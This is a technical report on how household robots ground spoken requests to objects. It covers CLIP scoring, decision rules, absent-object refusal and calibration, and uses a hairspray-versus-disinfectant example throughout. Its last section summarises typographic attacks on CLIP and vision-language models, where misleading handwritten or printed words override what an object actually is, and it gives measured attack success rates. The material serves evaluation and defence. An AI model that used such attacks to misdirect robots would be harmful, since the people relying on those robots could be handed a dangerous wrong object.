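# Open-vocabulary object grounding in household robots and how to verify the intended object

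## How a household robot connects words to objects

Object grounding is the step in which a robot decides which physical object, or which region of its camera image, a phrase refers to. Older robots chose from a fixed list of classes, and engineers had to train them on pictures of every kind of object they might fetch. An open-vocabulary robot accepts free text, so a person can ask for hairspray even if nobody has specifically trained the robot to recognize it. This works because the recognition software has learned from very large collections of captioned pictures. The software therefore links words to objects using whatever captions and pictures tend to have in common, which includes much more than what the objects are.

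The example used throughout is a person telling a robot, "Bring me the hairspray." The shelf holds a can of hairspray, a can of disinfectant and a folded towel. The hairspray is the target, the object the person intends. All three objects are candidates, meaning the robot considers them as possible targets. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a robot that mistakes disinfectant for hairspray as its example of a dangerous wrong choice. This report adds the towel as an object that is hard to mistake for a spray can. Dropping the can is a visible failure, but the robot's own log would show handing over the disinfectant as a completed task.

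### Learning from captions

The best-known tool for comparing pictures with words is CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training. Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They trained two networks together on 400 million pairs of images and texts. One network turns an image into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into an embedding of the same length. Training pushes an image and its own caption close together, and the measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

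cos(v, t) = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

Here v is the image embedding and t is the text embedding. The numerator multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides out their lengths, so only direction matters. The result is 1 when the embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Training runs in batches. Take N images with their N captions. The networks compute the similarity of every image with every caption, which gives a grid of N² numbers with the true pairs on the diagonal. For each image, the procedure multiplies its row of similarities by a scale factor λ, exponentiates them, and divides by the row's total, so that the row becomes a set of shares adding up to one. (This operation is the softmax.) The loss is the negative logarithm of the share that went to the true caption. With s_ij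 for the similarity of image i and caption j, the image half of the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ_i log [ exp(λ s_ii) / Σ_j exp(λ s_ij) ]

The other half of the loss applies the same calculation to the columns, matching each caption to its image, and the full loss is the average of the two halves. Training also adjusts λ, up to a cap of 100.

Several successors follow this approach. According to *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026), OpenCLIP scaled the training to billions of pairs, SigLIP replaced the softmax with a sigmoid applied to each pair separately, and SigLIP 2 combined several losses. The term "CLIP-style encoder" covers all of them.

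The loss is lower when an image's embedding matches its own caption better than the other captions in the batch. It doesn't refer to objects, so training reinforces any feature that helps with this matching. For example, a web photo might show a spray can with HAIRSPRAY across the front and have a caption that contains the word "hairspray". The network could match the two by the shape of the can and its nozzle, or by the letters. The letters are the better clue because they also distinguish the can from every other spray can in the batch.

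To measure how often captions repeat text printed in the picture, Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran text-spotting software on the nearly two billion images of LAION-2B, the public collection behind OpenCLIP. Text appeared in 54.6% of the images. About 15% of all caption words appeared in the picture exactly, or about 30% counting near matches. When they painted over the printed text, the mean similarity between image and caption, as scored by OpenAI's CLIP, fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over similarly shaped areas, taken from the positions of text in other images, lowered it only to 0.326, so the missing pixels explain little of the drop.

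LAION-2B is imperfect evidence because its makers used OpenAI's CLIP to discard pairs that scored below 0.28, so the collection over-represents whatever that model already favoured. Lin and colleagues therefore also trained new models on subsets that differed in how much the captions repeated the words printed in the images. Models trained on captions that repeated those words became good at spotting text but lost most of their ability to recognise objects in standard tests. This is much stronger evidence of cause than the word counts. However, some images scored higher once their printed text was removed.

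An encoder can learn to link a word to an object's usual surroundings in a similar way. *SAGE* (2025) gives the example of a picture captioned "a photo of a landbird". The caption doesn't mention the land behind the bird, but if most landbird pictures show land, the encoder can associate the word with land. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested for this by masking groups of image patches and measuring how the prediction changed. In one picture, CLIP's answer "water ouzel" depended on the water around the bird. The same paper cautions against blaming the background for every mistake, because most of the failures it examined were confusions between closely related things.

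Printed text, colour and background are surface cues, which are visible features that correlate with an object's name but don't establish what the object is. On the shelf, these cues are usually right, since a can with HAIRSPRAY on it nearly always contains hairspray. Relying on them is therefore useful, but ordinary use will rarely reveal that the robot does so. The two cans are also a closely related pair, so the robot could confuse them even without a misleading cue.

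### From camera image to grasp

In a modular pipeline, separate programs find the objects, name them, remember where they are and move the arm. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) describes one such pipeline step by step. It runs in simulation on a modified version of HomeRobot, an open-source benchmark for fetching and placing household objects. Applied to the shelf, it would work as follows.

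1. A detector called Detic examines the colour-and-depth image and proposes regions. Each comes with a box, a mask marking the exact pixels, and a distance. The two cans and the towel give three regions.
2. The software cuts a rectangular crop around each region. A rectangle also takes in some of what lies behind or beside the object, so the crop of the disinfectant may include an edge of the hairspray can.
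3. CLIP's image encoder turns each crop into an embedding, and its text encoder does the same with the requested phrase.
4. The software computes the cosine similarity of each crop with the phrase. If the best score exceeds 0.28, that candidate gets the label of the goal object, whatever Detic had named it.
5. Using the depth readings, the software projects the labelled pixels into a grid of 5 cm cells. This is the semantic map, the robot's stored record of which named object is where.
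6. A planner with four states (go to the object, pick, go to the destination, place) looks up the goal in the map, and a path-finding program computes a route around obstacles.
7. The robot picks up whatever the map has at that location. The simulator settles this by checking that the robot is near enough. A real gripper would also have to find a hold on the can.

The threshold in step 4 came from observing the system. In runs without deceptive text, wrong objects scored between 0.17 and 0.25, and the true goal scored between 0.28 and 0.30. Both ranges are narrow for a measure that can in principle run from −1 to 1. From step 5 onwards, the planner works with a label and a location, and the system does not compare the picture with the phrase again.

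The unmodified HomeRobot uses Detic to both locate and name objects. Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP to study a design other robots use, in which one model locates objects and another names them, so their numbers come from a reconstruction of that design. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier physical robot that divides the work this way to clear objects off the floor. A detector called ViLD finds the nearest object in an overhead picture. The robot drives up to it and takes a close-up, and CLIP picks the best category from a short list. A language model derives rules from the owner's examples, and these rules determine where the object goes. The robot put away 85.0% of objects correctly in real rooms. Its naming errors are discussed later, with the tests of colour and material.

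TidyBot uses CLIP to compare one picture with several names, whereas a fetching robot compares one phrase with several pictures. CLIP's training loss covers both matching images to captions and matching captions to images, so either use is legitimate, but they pose different problems for a tester. TidyBot errs when a wrong name scores higher than the right one, while the fetching robot errs when a wrong can scores higher than the right one. Adding "disinfectant" to the fetching robot's vocabulary would not change which can it picks unless the software also scored that word.

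The modular design lets a tester inspect the regions, crops, scores and map entries to find out whether the robot missed the hairspray, scored it too low or recorded it in the wrong place on the map. *Dynamic Resilient Spatio-Semantic Memory with Hybrid Localization for Mobile Manipulation* (2026) keeps the modular design for another reason, arguing that skills learned by imitation or trial and error still generalise poorly to object types and room layouts absent from their training.

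### Detectors, vision-language models and direct action

A language-conditioned detector merges the first four steps by taking the phrase and the image together and returning only the matching regions. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a current example from Meta. Given a short noun phrase, the SAM 3 model returns a mask and a score for every matching object. The score is the product of two estimates: how likely the named thing is to appear anywhere in the image, and, if it does, how likely this particular region is to match it. Having separate estimates helps with checking, because the robot should respond differently when there is no hairspray in the image than when a particular can is not the hairspray. SAM 3 is designed to take only simple phrases such as "red apple" and leaves longer descriptions to a language model working alongside it.

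A detector's confidence score can still be high when the target is hidden. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (He, 2026) compares three detectors' confidence with the actual visibility of targets hidden in controlled clutter. The confidence of Grounding DINO, an older language-conditioned detector, barely changed as the share of scenes with a visible target fell from all of them to one in eight. It reported the hidden target as present in about nine out of ten scenes because it detected other objects of the same category. SAM 3 and OWLv2 did better because their confidence tended to fall with visibility, but under heavy occlusion they too failed to identify which object was the target.

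A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text, and engineers can have it answer with a location. Zhang and colleagues sort these models by the form of the answer. Molmo returns the coordinates of a point, and Qwen2.5-VL returns a box. A VLM can also score regions that other software has already marked in the image. The form affects accuracy. On RefCOCO, a standard set of photographs with phrases that each identify an object, Qwen2.5-VL found the right region 82.6% of the time when it drew its own box and 64.3% when it scored marked regions. On RoboRefIt, a set made for robot grasping, the figures were 76.4% and 46.3%. Newer VLMs will have different scores, and the gap between the two methods may also have changed.

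A VLM can handle requests that a simple noun phrase can't capture, such as "the one I used this morning", provided it has the relevant pictures. Its output, a point or box, carries less information than a table of scores. A tester can draw it on the image and see where it falls, but software must still match it to an object, and a point near the place where two cans touch could match either. Zhang and colleagues observe that robots typically use VLMs as black boxes, with no accessible confidence. Prompting the model for its confidence produces a number, but that number comes from the same network as the answer and inherits its biases.

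A vision-language-action model, or VLA, turns images and an instruction into robot movements. *VLAMotor* (2026) distinguishes monolithic VLAs such as OpenVLA, which use a single network, from hierarchical ones such as π0.5, in which a planning component first breaks the task into simple actions. A monolithic VLA need not produce a list of candidates or a label that a tester can read, so the choice between the two cans may first become visible when the arm starts to move. VLAs still often use CLIP-style training. *MemoryVLA++* (2026), for example, feeds its camera images through SigLIP and, in parallel, through DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. A language model then combines the result with the instruction. The architecture alone does not determine whether the surface cues learned by SigLIP affect the robot's movements, so this has to be tested by experiment.

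### What recent household robots use

Systems from 2026 mix these designs. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement for humanoids, in which a VLM interprets the request, a VLA produces commands, and a controller coordinates the body. The *HomeBody* robot itself has no VLA. Instead, a commercial VLM, GPT Astra, calls ready-made skills for walking, picking and opening drawers, and uses a memory of stored camera images. In one demonstration, the robot fetches someone's forgotten medicine, which is out of view when the request is made. *MobiAgent* (2026) keeps the VLA. Its planner breaks "Pick up the bottle and place it in the trash can" into steps such as "move to the bottle" and "pick up the bottle", and passes them to versions of π0.5 fine-tuned for each skill. The plan doesn't identify a particular bottle, so if there were two on the table, the VLA would have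 to choose between them.

Recent systems still use explicit grounding. *Decide Before You Move* (2026) put SAM 3 on a Fetch robot, which found the requested object in 13 of 15 trials in a cluttered laboratory. In one kind of failure, the object lay on the floor away from any furniture, where the robot never pointed its camera. In *FEIJOA* (2026), a language-model agent queries a grounding tool when the request arrives, instead of relying on a ready-made map. *Embodied Multimodal Grounding for Open-Vocabulary Mobile Manipulation via Semantic 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026) adds a labeled three-dimensional model of the workspace to a VLA. With views from several angles, that robot succeeded in 74% of heavily cluttered trials, compared with 52% for a version with a single view. It also stopped trying to grasp photographs of objects, a mistake that depth information should prevent.

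Reports disagree on how much of the remaining trouble comes from grounding. *FEIJOA* had 15 failures in 50 trials on a Spot robot, 13 from physical skills and 2 from grounding and reasoning combined. *OASIS* (2026) tested a three-room household and succeeded in 86.7% of 30 trials with furniture and objects in fixed places, and in 76.7% of 30 trials with objects moved around. It lists perception and long-range reasoning as the main causes of failure. *OASIS* deliberately filled the rooms with similar-looking objects, which probably explains part of the difference between the reports. The tasks also differed, and *OASIS* tested finding objects without picking them up.

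Headline success rates are even less helpful. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that Helix 2.5, from the robot maker Figure, completed 56% of its trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. This is an impressive advance in coping with new homes, but it doesn't show how the robot would choose between two spray cans.

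### What the match score means

When a design does expose scores, people can easily read too much into them. Suppose a CLIP-style encoder compares the three crops from the shelf with the word "hairspray". The scores below are invented for illustration. The usual next step is to apply the softmax used in training, with the scale at its cap of 100.

| Candidate | Cosine similarity | Times 100 | Exponential, relative to the top score | Share |
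| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hairspray | 0.27 | 27 | 1 | 73% |
| Disinfectant | 0.26 | 26 | e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368 | 27% |
| Towel | 0.19 | 19 | e⁻⁸ ≈ 0.0003 | 0.02% |

The 73% ranks the first can relative to the other two crops and is not the probability that it is the hairspray. Much of its size comes from the scale factor of 100, without which the same scores would give 34%, 34% and 32%. With the scale factor, each 0.01 increase in a candidate's cosine similarity multiplies its share relative to the other candidates by about 2.7, and a slight change of camera angle might move a score by 0.01.

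The shares also depend only on the differences between scores. If all three scores fall by 0.10, to 0.17, 0.16 and 0.09, the shares are still 73%, 27% and 0.02%, although 0.17 is at the bottom of the range that Iranmanesh and Liu measured for wrong objects. The shares add up to 100% even when the hairspray is in another room. If a second can of hairspray appears on the shelf with a score of 0.27, the first can's share drops from 73% to 42%, although the first can and its score are unchanged.

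A reported score of 73% is the robot's chance of being right only if it picks the correct object in about 73 of every 100 cases where it reports that score. This property is called calibration, and establishing it requires comparing the robot's choices with known answers.

Raw similarity avoids some of these problems because it does not depend on what else is on the shelf, but it has no fixed meaning either. Lin and colleagues found that web images with their full captions averaged between 0.32 and 0.34, while in the simulated household even the correct object never scored above 0.30 against the requested phrase, so a threshold chosen for one kind of image and text will not carry over to another. In the example, a robot that goes by shares would fetch the hairspray at 73%, while one that uses the 0.28 threshold would find no match.

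## Choosing among candidates when scores are close or the object is missing

Once the candidates have scores, the robot needs a rule for choosing among them. The simplest is to take the highest score. As Deka, Sethi and Ali observe in *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding* (2026), this rule always selects something, however poorly the candidates fit the phrase. A designer can also require a minimum score, require a margin over the runner-up, or have the software check separately whether the object is present.

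### The shelf without the hairspray

Suppose somebody has moved the hairspray to the bathroom. The disinfectant still scores 0.26 against "hairspray" and the towel still scores 0.19. With the same softmax as before, at a scale of 100, the disinfectant's share is

1 / (1 + e^(−100 × (0.26 − 0.19))) = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁷) ≈ 99.9%

With the hairspray on the shelf, the hairspray had a 73% share and the disinfectant had 27%. Removing the hairspray leaves the disinfectant's score unchanged but raises its share to 99.9%, because it has no close competitor left. A robot that treats the top share as confidence will therefore report higher confidence when the target is missing than when it is present. This happens when the target has one look-alike among otherwise unrelated objects. If two similar cans of disinfectant remained, each would get about half.

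A margin rule has the same flaw because it relies on the same differences. The ratio of two candidates' shares is e^(100 × the difference in their scores), so with only two candidates, requiring a 90% share is the same as requiring a margin of ln(9)/100, or about 0.022.

| Rule | Hairspray on the shelf (0.27, 0.26, 0.19) | Hairspray removed (0.26, 0.19) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest score | Hairspray | Disinfectant |
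| Share of at least 90% | No choice (73%) | Disinfectant (99.9%) |
| Margin of at least 0.02 | No choice (0.01) | Disinfectant (0.07) |
| Minimum score of 0.25 | Hairspray, as the highest above it | Disinfectant |
| Minimum score of 0.28 | No choice | No choice |

Here the share and margin rules stop the robot from grasping when the right can is on the shelf and let it grasp the disinfectant when the can is missing, which is the reverse of what the person wants. A margin of 0.01 is still a good reason to look again from another angle, but it can't show whether the leading candidate is a good match. The margin rule also blocks harmless choices, since two identical cans of hairspray would tie even though either would do.

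If only the disinfectant were left, its share would be 100% and there would be no runner-up, so only a minimum score could reject it. That minimum is hard to choose because only a value between 0.26 and 0.27 handles both shelves correctly. The 0.28 minimum from the HomeRobot experiment would reject the hairspray here.

A minimum score chosen for one detector doesn't carry over to another either. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) counts false detections of people in 4,400 forest images without any people. At a minimum score of 0.25, GLIP detected a person in every image, about 21 times per image. OmDet-Turbo did so in 43% of images, Grounding DINO in 27% and OWLv2 in none. OWLv2 may have avoided false detections only because its scores are generally low. In He's clutter experiments, its average score was 0.12 even with the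 target unobstructed, so a minimum of 0.25 would probably have rejected most real targets too.

A detector can also have a low false-alarm rate because the test was easy. In a small test in *LexiDet-OVD* (2026), OWL-ViT, the predecessor of OWLv2, searched 100 images for classes that weren't in them. It returned at least one box scoring 0.10 or more in 649 of 17,947 queries (3.6%), and the rate was 3.7% with reworded class names. Most of those classes probably didn't resemble anything in the image. It is harder to recognize that hairspray is missing when a can of disinfectant is in view, so a household test should include absent objects whose look-alikes are present. Conformal prediction, covered in a later section, can use held-out examples to set a score cut-off. VLAs may not provide a score to compare with a cut-off, and some reach for objects that testers have removed.

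### How wording changes the choice

The scores also depend on how the person phrases the request. Deka and colleagues tested this in April 2026 with a two-stage pipeline. The object detector DETR found the people in 263 photographs, an average of seven per photograph, and a small CLIP model picked the crop that best matched a prompt. The candidates were the same for every prompt, so only the wording could change the choice. Two of the six prompts were "a person" and "a human", and the others asked for people in general, a pedestrian, a woman and a boy wearing a hat.

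The prompts led to more than one selection in over 55% of the photographs, with a mean of 2.11 different selections per photograph. That overstates the problem, because some of the prompts aren't synonyms. "A woman" and "a boy with a hat" should lead to different selections, and did in 46% of photographs. Better evidence comes from "a person" and "a human", which led to different selections in 17% of photographs although their text embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.94. For "a person" and "a pedestrian", the figure was 24%. These rates include photographs with only one candidate, which every prompt had to select, so disagreement was more common where there was a choice.

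These are rates of inconsistency, and the study doesn't convert them into error rates. In a picture of seven people, "a person" fits all of them, so choosing a different one isn't an error. A household request usually has one right answer, and a change of wording matters only if it moves the choice away from that answer. But any system that picks the highest-scoring object can switch objects after a tiny change in scores when the top two are close. With the hairspray at 0.27 and the disinfectant at 0.26, a rewording that shifts the gap by slightly more than 0.01 in the disinfectant's favor is enough to change the choice.

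A common remedy is to score each candidate against several prompts and average. To see what this does, let v be a candidate's image embedding and t₁ to t_K the text embeddings of K prompts, all scaled to length 1. The average score is

(1/K) Σ_k (v · t_k) = v · t̄

where t̄ is the mean of the text embeddings. Averaging therefore ranks the candidates exactly as a single prompt with embedding t̄ would. The result may be a better prompt or a worse one, but close scores remain just as fragile, and the rule still selects something when the target is missing.

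Deka and colleagues argue that averaging makes things worse by favouring regions that match every prompt moderately well over a region that matches the right prompt strongly. Suppose "hairspray" scores 0.27 for the hairspray on the shelf and 0.26 for the disinfectant, while "spray can" scores 0.26 and 0.28. The averages are 0.265 and 0.27, so the disinfectant wins because of the vaguer phrase. Deka and colleagues support their claim with example pictures, not with accuracy measured against known answers. Averaging close synonyms may well do better than averaging their mixed set of six prompts. They also tested only one older pipeline, so it remains unclear whether detectors that use the phrase while searching the image behave the same way.

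*VLM-guided Grounding Expert for Generalised Referring Expression Comprehension* (2026), by a team at Spirit AI in Beijing, gives a partial answer. It tests models on the robot scenes of RoboRefIt with the original requests, paraphrases, and requests with extra context, such as "The red cups can wait; find the blue bowl." The measure is F1, which penalises both missed objects and extra ones. Grounding DINO, trained on the original requests, scored 94.4% on those, 89.8% on paraphrases and 62.6% with added context. Qwen3.5-9B, a VLM not trained on the task, scored lower on the original requests but stayed between 76% and 77% on all three. For a detector, then, a passing mention of the towel could cause more errors than an unusual word for hairspray. Having a language model reduce the request to "hairspray" before the search should help, provided it keeps the right noun.

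### Judging presence separately from location

SAM 3 addresses the missing-object problem inside the detector. Its decoder uses 200 learned queries, each of which proposes a region. Deciding whether an object is in the image benefits from the whole scene, whereas outlining it is a local task. Carion and colleagues therefore added a presence token, an extra learned input used only to estimate whether the named object appears in the image. The queries estimate only how well each region matches if the object is present. SAM 3 multiplies the two estimates to score each region.

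By default, SAM 3 keeps regions that score at least 0.5. Suppose the hairspray is gone and the disinfectant is by far the best match, at 0.9. If the presence estimate is 0.05, the disinfectant's total score is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, and SAM 3 returns nothing. Removing the hairspray doesn't raise this total, as it would a softmax share. But if the presence estimate is wrongly 0.9, the total is 0.81 and SAM 3 returns the disinfectant.

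Training follows the same split. The presence token is trained on every image to predict whether the object is there, while the regions' match scores are trained only on images that contain it. Carion and colleagues trained shorter versions of the model with and without the token. With the token, the correlation between the model's yes-or-no answers and the truth, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, rose from 0.77 to 0.82. The quality of the masks on images containing the object fell slightly, from 65.4 to 63.4. The combined score, which multiplies the two, rose from 50.7 to 52.2.

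The choice of training examples appears to matter more. In a separate experiment, training with 30 hard negatives per image instead of none raised the presence correlation from 0.44 to 0.68 and left mask quality almost unchanged. A hard negative is a phrase for an absent object that an earlier version of SAM 3 wrongly detected, such as "hairspray" for a picture of the disinfectant. Replacing SAM 3's presence score with one from a language model that the researchers had trained to check its output also raised the combined score from 54.0 to 61.2, compared with 72.8 for people.

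Even with its presence token, SAM 3 can still accept the wrong object. In *From Pixels to Concepts*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited photographs to give objects misleading features, then prompted models with the names those features suggested. SAM 3 accepted 21.2% of the misleading names overall and 66.3% where the edit had changed the object's material. One such edit turned a dove into crystal, and the misleading name was "living dove". Adding a VLM, GPT-5.5, to check SAM 3's results lowered the overall rate to 13.5% but raised the rate for misleading surroundings from 7.9% to 12.0%.

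A presence score also covers a kind of object, but the person may want a particular one. In He's clutter scenes, SAM 3's presence score was no better than chance at distinguishing a hidden target from a visible one. If the household owns two cans of hairspray and the person wants the one behind the other, a correct judgement that hairspray is present doesn't establish whether the can they want is visible.

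A model can also make the opposite error and reject an object it has located. Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026) report this error in *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*. SAM 3 outputs both separate objects and a map of all pixels that match the phrase. The researchers read this map before the presence score could suppress it. On photographs of transparent objects, SAM 3 accepted the prompt "glass" in 93% of images and "see-through object" in 1%. Yet the maps for the two prompts were almost equally good, overlapping the true region by 0.88 and 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1.

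One option is to switch off the presence judgement by setting it to one. Across seven kinds of prompt, this raised the share of present objects that SAM 3 returned from 35.9% to 90.5%, but cut the share of absent objects that it correctly rejected from 99.6% to 22.4%. Wu and colleagues got better results by training a separate presence decoder on images verified to lack the requested object. This returned 98.8% of present objects and correctly rejected 84.7% of absent ones.

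The 35.9% figure is a poor guide to household performance, because the seven kinds of prompt included edges, skeletons and camouflaged objects. For ordinary object names, SAM 3's median acceptance rate was 99%, so "hairspray" is unlikely to trigger the problem, though "the see-through bottle" might. A plain noun did better than a descriptive phrase in all 18 pairs the researchers compared, so a robot that gets no result for a description could try a noun before concluding that the object is missing. A strong map with a low presence score is also worth logging, because it points to a different fault from an empty map.

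### Checking a candidate against other names

Other systems treat the missing object as part of the language task. Referring expression comprehension means finding the one region that a phrase describes, and its standard tests assume that the region exists. Generalised referring expression comprehension also allows phrases that match several objects or no object, so "none" can be the correct answer.

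Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *VIRO*, built a system that can stop with that answer. A language model turns the request into a short program, such as "find the cans, then keep those left of the towel". Each step checks its own result, and if nothing passes, the program ends without a choice. The step that finds objects takes the detector's proposals and uses CLIP to compare each crop with the requested name and with a bank of K common categories, one at a time:

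S = (1/K) Σ_k exp(s/τ) / [exp(s/τ) + exp(c_k/τ)]

Here s is the crop's similarity to the requested name, c_k is its similarity to the k-th other name, and τ is a temperature, equivalent to 1/λ in the earlier softmax. The system accepts the crop if S reaches a threshold, which it can adjust for each name. Because S is computed from one crop's similarities to different names, removing the hairspray from the scene doesn't change the disinfectant's score.

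This check should work well against gross mistakes and less well against confusion between similar objects. Suppose the bank has 50 names, including "disinfectant", and the disinfectant can matches that name 0.04 better than it matches "hairspray". With τ at 0.01, "hairspray" scores only 2% in that comparison. If the other 49 names are unrelated, such as "dog" and "chair", and "hairspray" scores nearly 100% against each, the average is still about 98%. Using the lowest score instead of the average would expose the mistake, but only if the bank included "disinfectant".

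When a phrase matched nothing in the image, *VIRO* correctly returned no region 50.2% of the time on a set about people and 52.9% on a set about objects. When the target was present, it found the right region 71.9% and 60.8% of the time. Three older methods that rank ready-made regions always returned one, and ViperGPT, which also turns requests into programs, gave no answer at most 0.2% of the time when the target was absent. Much of *VIRO*'s gain came from its step-by-step structure. On the people set, the CLIP check with adjusted thresholds raised correct rejections of absent targets from 39.3% to 50.2% but lowered correct answers for present targets from 74.6% to 71.9%. That trade-off is reasonable, but the system still returned a region for about half of the absent targets.

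A plain instruction can work almost as well with a large VLM. Park and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-VL-72B on the people set. Adding a sentence that told it to return an empty list if the object wasn't there raised the rate at which it correctly declined from 3.1% to 47.3%, while accuracy on real targets fell only from 94.7% to 91.7%. The model had the advantage of training on the same family of pictures, and it took about nine seconds per request. Even so, it makes sense to try the extra sentence before building anything more elaborate.

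### Training a model to answer "none"

With smaller models, the instruction may not be enough. Yang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching MLLMs to Say No*, found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B almost always drew a box, even when the prompt told it how to decline. They attribute this to its training, which occasionally rewarded a random box but never rewarded "none". In August 2026 they published a method for training the model to decline, using 1,000 requests for objects that were present and 1,000 for absent ones.

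Yang and colleagues start from GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model produces several answers to the same request and learns from how each one scores relative to the group. If the requested object is absent and every answer is a bounding box, every answer scores zero and the model learns nothing. Their version, RC-GRPO, inserts the answer "There are none" into such a group. When the object is present, a good box scores 1, a bad box 0 and a refusal −1. When it is absent, a refusal scores 1 and a box 0. Because refusing is easier to learn than locating, the method also scales down the learning signal from requests for absent objects. A second stage rewards the model for explaining what doesn't match.

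| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Present objects located | Absent objects refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No refusal training | 73.6% | 5.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers | 30.1% | 95.4% |
| Standard GRPO | 56.9% | 80.0% |
| RC-GRPO | 69.6% | 61.1% |

Ordinary fine-tuning mostly taught the model to refuse, but this didn't carry over to a different test set, where it refused only 12.8% of requests for absent objects. RC-GRPO kept most of the original accuracy. Its scaling factor sets the balance between locating present objects and refusing absent ones. In the first stage of training, the model scored 73.6% on present objects and 19.6% on absent ones with a factor of 0.2, and 60.9% and 74.5% with a factor of 1.

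Yang and colleagues call a model with higher overall accuracy strictly superior, but the ranking depends on how often the object is missing. Their test had three present objects for every absent one. If q is the share of requests for absent objects, RC-GRPO and standard GRPO are equally accurate when

69.6(1 − q) + 61.1q = 56.9(1 − q) + 80.0q

which gives q ≈ 0.40. Above 40%, standard GRPO gets more answers right. A robot searching a home could easily pass that point, since most of the places it looks won't contain the hairspray.

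The rewards are also questionable for a robot that acts on the answer. If the hairspray is on the shelf, pointing at the disinfectant earns 0 and declining earns −1, so training favours pointing at the wrong can over declining. That suits a test of locating things in photographs, but when a robot declines, it delays the person, whereas if it picks the wrong can, somebody might spray disinfectant on their hair. A developer could change the rewards so that a confident wrong box scores below a refusal, but would then have to measure again how many real targets the model refuses.

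Newer models are better at refusing requests for absent objects even before refusal training. The same paper reports that Qwen3-VL-4B refused 58.3% of these requests without such training, compared with 51.6% for the much larger 235-billion-parameter model in the same family. The Spirit AI tests also suggest that the effect of refusal training on finding real targets depends on the scenes. On general photographs of people, fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B raised correct refusals from 27.2% to 89.4% but lowered its score on single targets from 90.4% to 73.9%. On the robot scenes, both improved, with refusals rising from 63.0% to 96.1% and single targets from 79.0% to 91.9%. The team's own design, which feeds a VLM's internal features into Grounding DINO, scored 97.5% on refusals and 94.5% on single targets in the robot scenes. It took 0.14 seconds per request, compared with 0.74 for the fine-tuned VLM.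 All these models had trained on scenes from the same collection as the test, so the figures are probably optimistic for a home that the robot hasn't seen before.

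## Testing whether printed words override appearance

A rule for choosing among candidates is only as reliable as their scores, and a can may score highly because of the words printed on it rather than its appearance. A tester can separate the two effects by changing the words and keeping the object the same. Researchers have run such tests since 2021, at first with handwritten words and a few everyday objects.

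### The discovery in CLIP

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, noticed that it was learning to read and was using text in pictures to classify them. He suggested testing whether misleading text could change its answers. Chelsea Voss ran the tests, and Goh, Olah and colleagues published the results in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* in March 2021. Putting handwritten labels with the wrong names on common objects often changed CLIP's answer. In the best-known example, reproduced in The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP classified an apple as an iPod because of a note saying "iPod". According to *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's announcement of the research, this takes only pen and paper.

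Printed words can override appearance partly because some neurons, the units that make up the image network, respond similarly to an object and its name. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and an image of the word "spider". Another responded to both piggy banks and the string "$$$".

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* also reports a larger, automated test. The researchers wrote the same text in eight fixed places on each of 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image classifiers, changing 7% to 8% of the pixels. A simple classifier trained on CLIP's output classified 95.4% of the pictures as waste containers when the text was "trash", 62.2% as great white sharks when it was "shark", and 36.4% as piggy banks when it was "$$$". These figures don't measure how often an arbitrary label would mislead CLIP, because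 the researchers had searched for text that worked well, and few household objects carry the same word eight times.

### SCAM's matched photographs

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, built a more realistic test. Nine people photographed objects in homes, shops and streets, each beside one sticky note with an unrelated handwritten English word. The 1,162 photographs cover 660 object labels and 206 attack words. Each photograph also has two edited versions, one with the word covered in the note's colour and one with the word digitally restored in a plain font. The object, lighting and note stay the same, so any difference between the versions comes from the word.

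The model has to choose between the object and the word. When a photo shows a clock beside a note with the word "taxi" on it, a CLIP-style encoder compares the photo with both names and picks the one with the higher cosine similarity. A VLM answers a multiple-choice question with the same two options. Across 99 encoders, handwritten words lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and digital words by 36.

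| Model | Word covered | Handwritten word | Digital word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's CLIP (ViT-L-14-336) | 99% | 34% | 26% |
| SigLIP (ViT-B-16) | 99% | 81% | 75% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 98% | 58% | 61% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99% | 85% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99% | 91% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 95% |

Guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's CLIP scored 34%, so it chose the handwritten word over the object in about two out of three photographs. The average drop of 26 points probably understates the effect on encoders good enough for a robot, because it includes thirteen of the 99 that had so little training that they scored only 73% to 91% with the words covered. The words made almost no difference to these thirteen, presumably because they can't read. Without them, the average drop is about 30 points.

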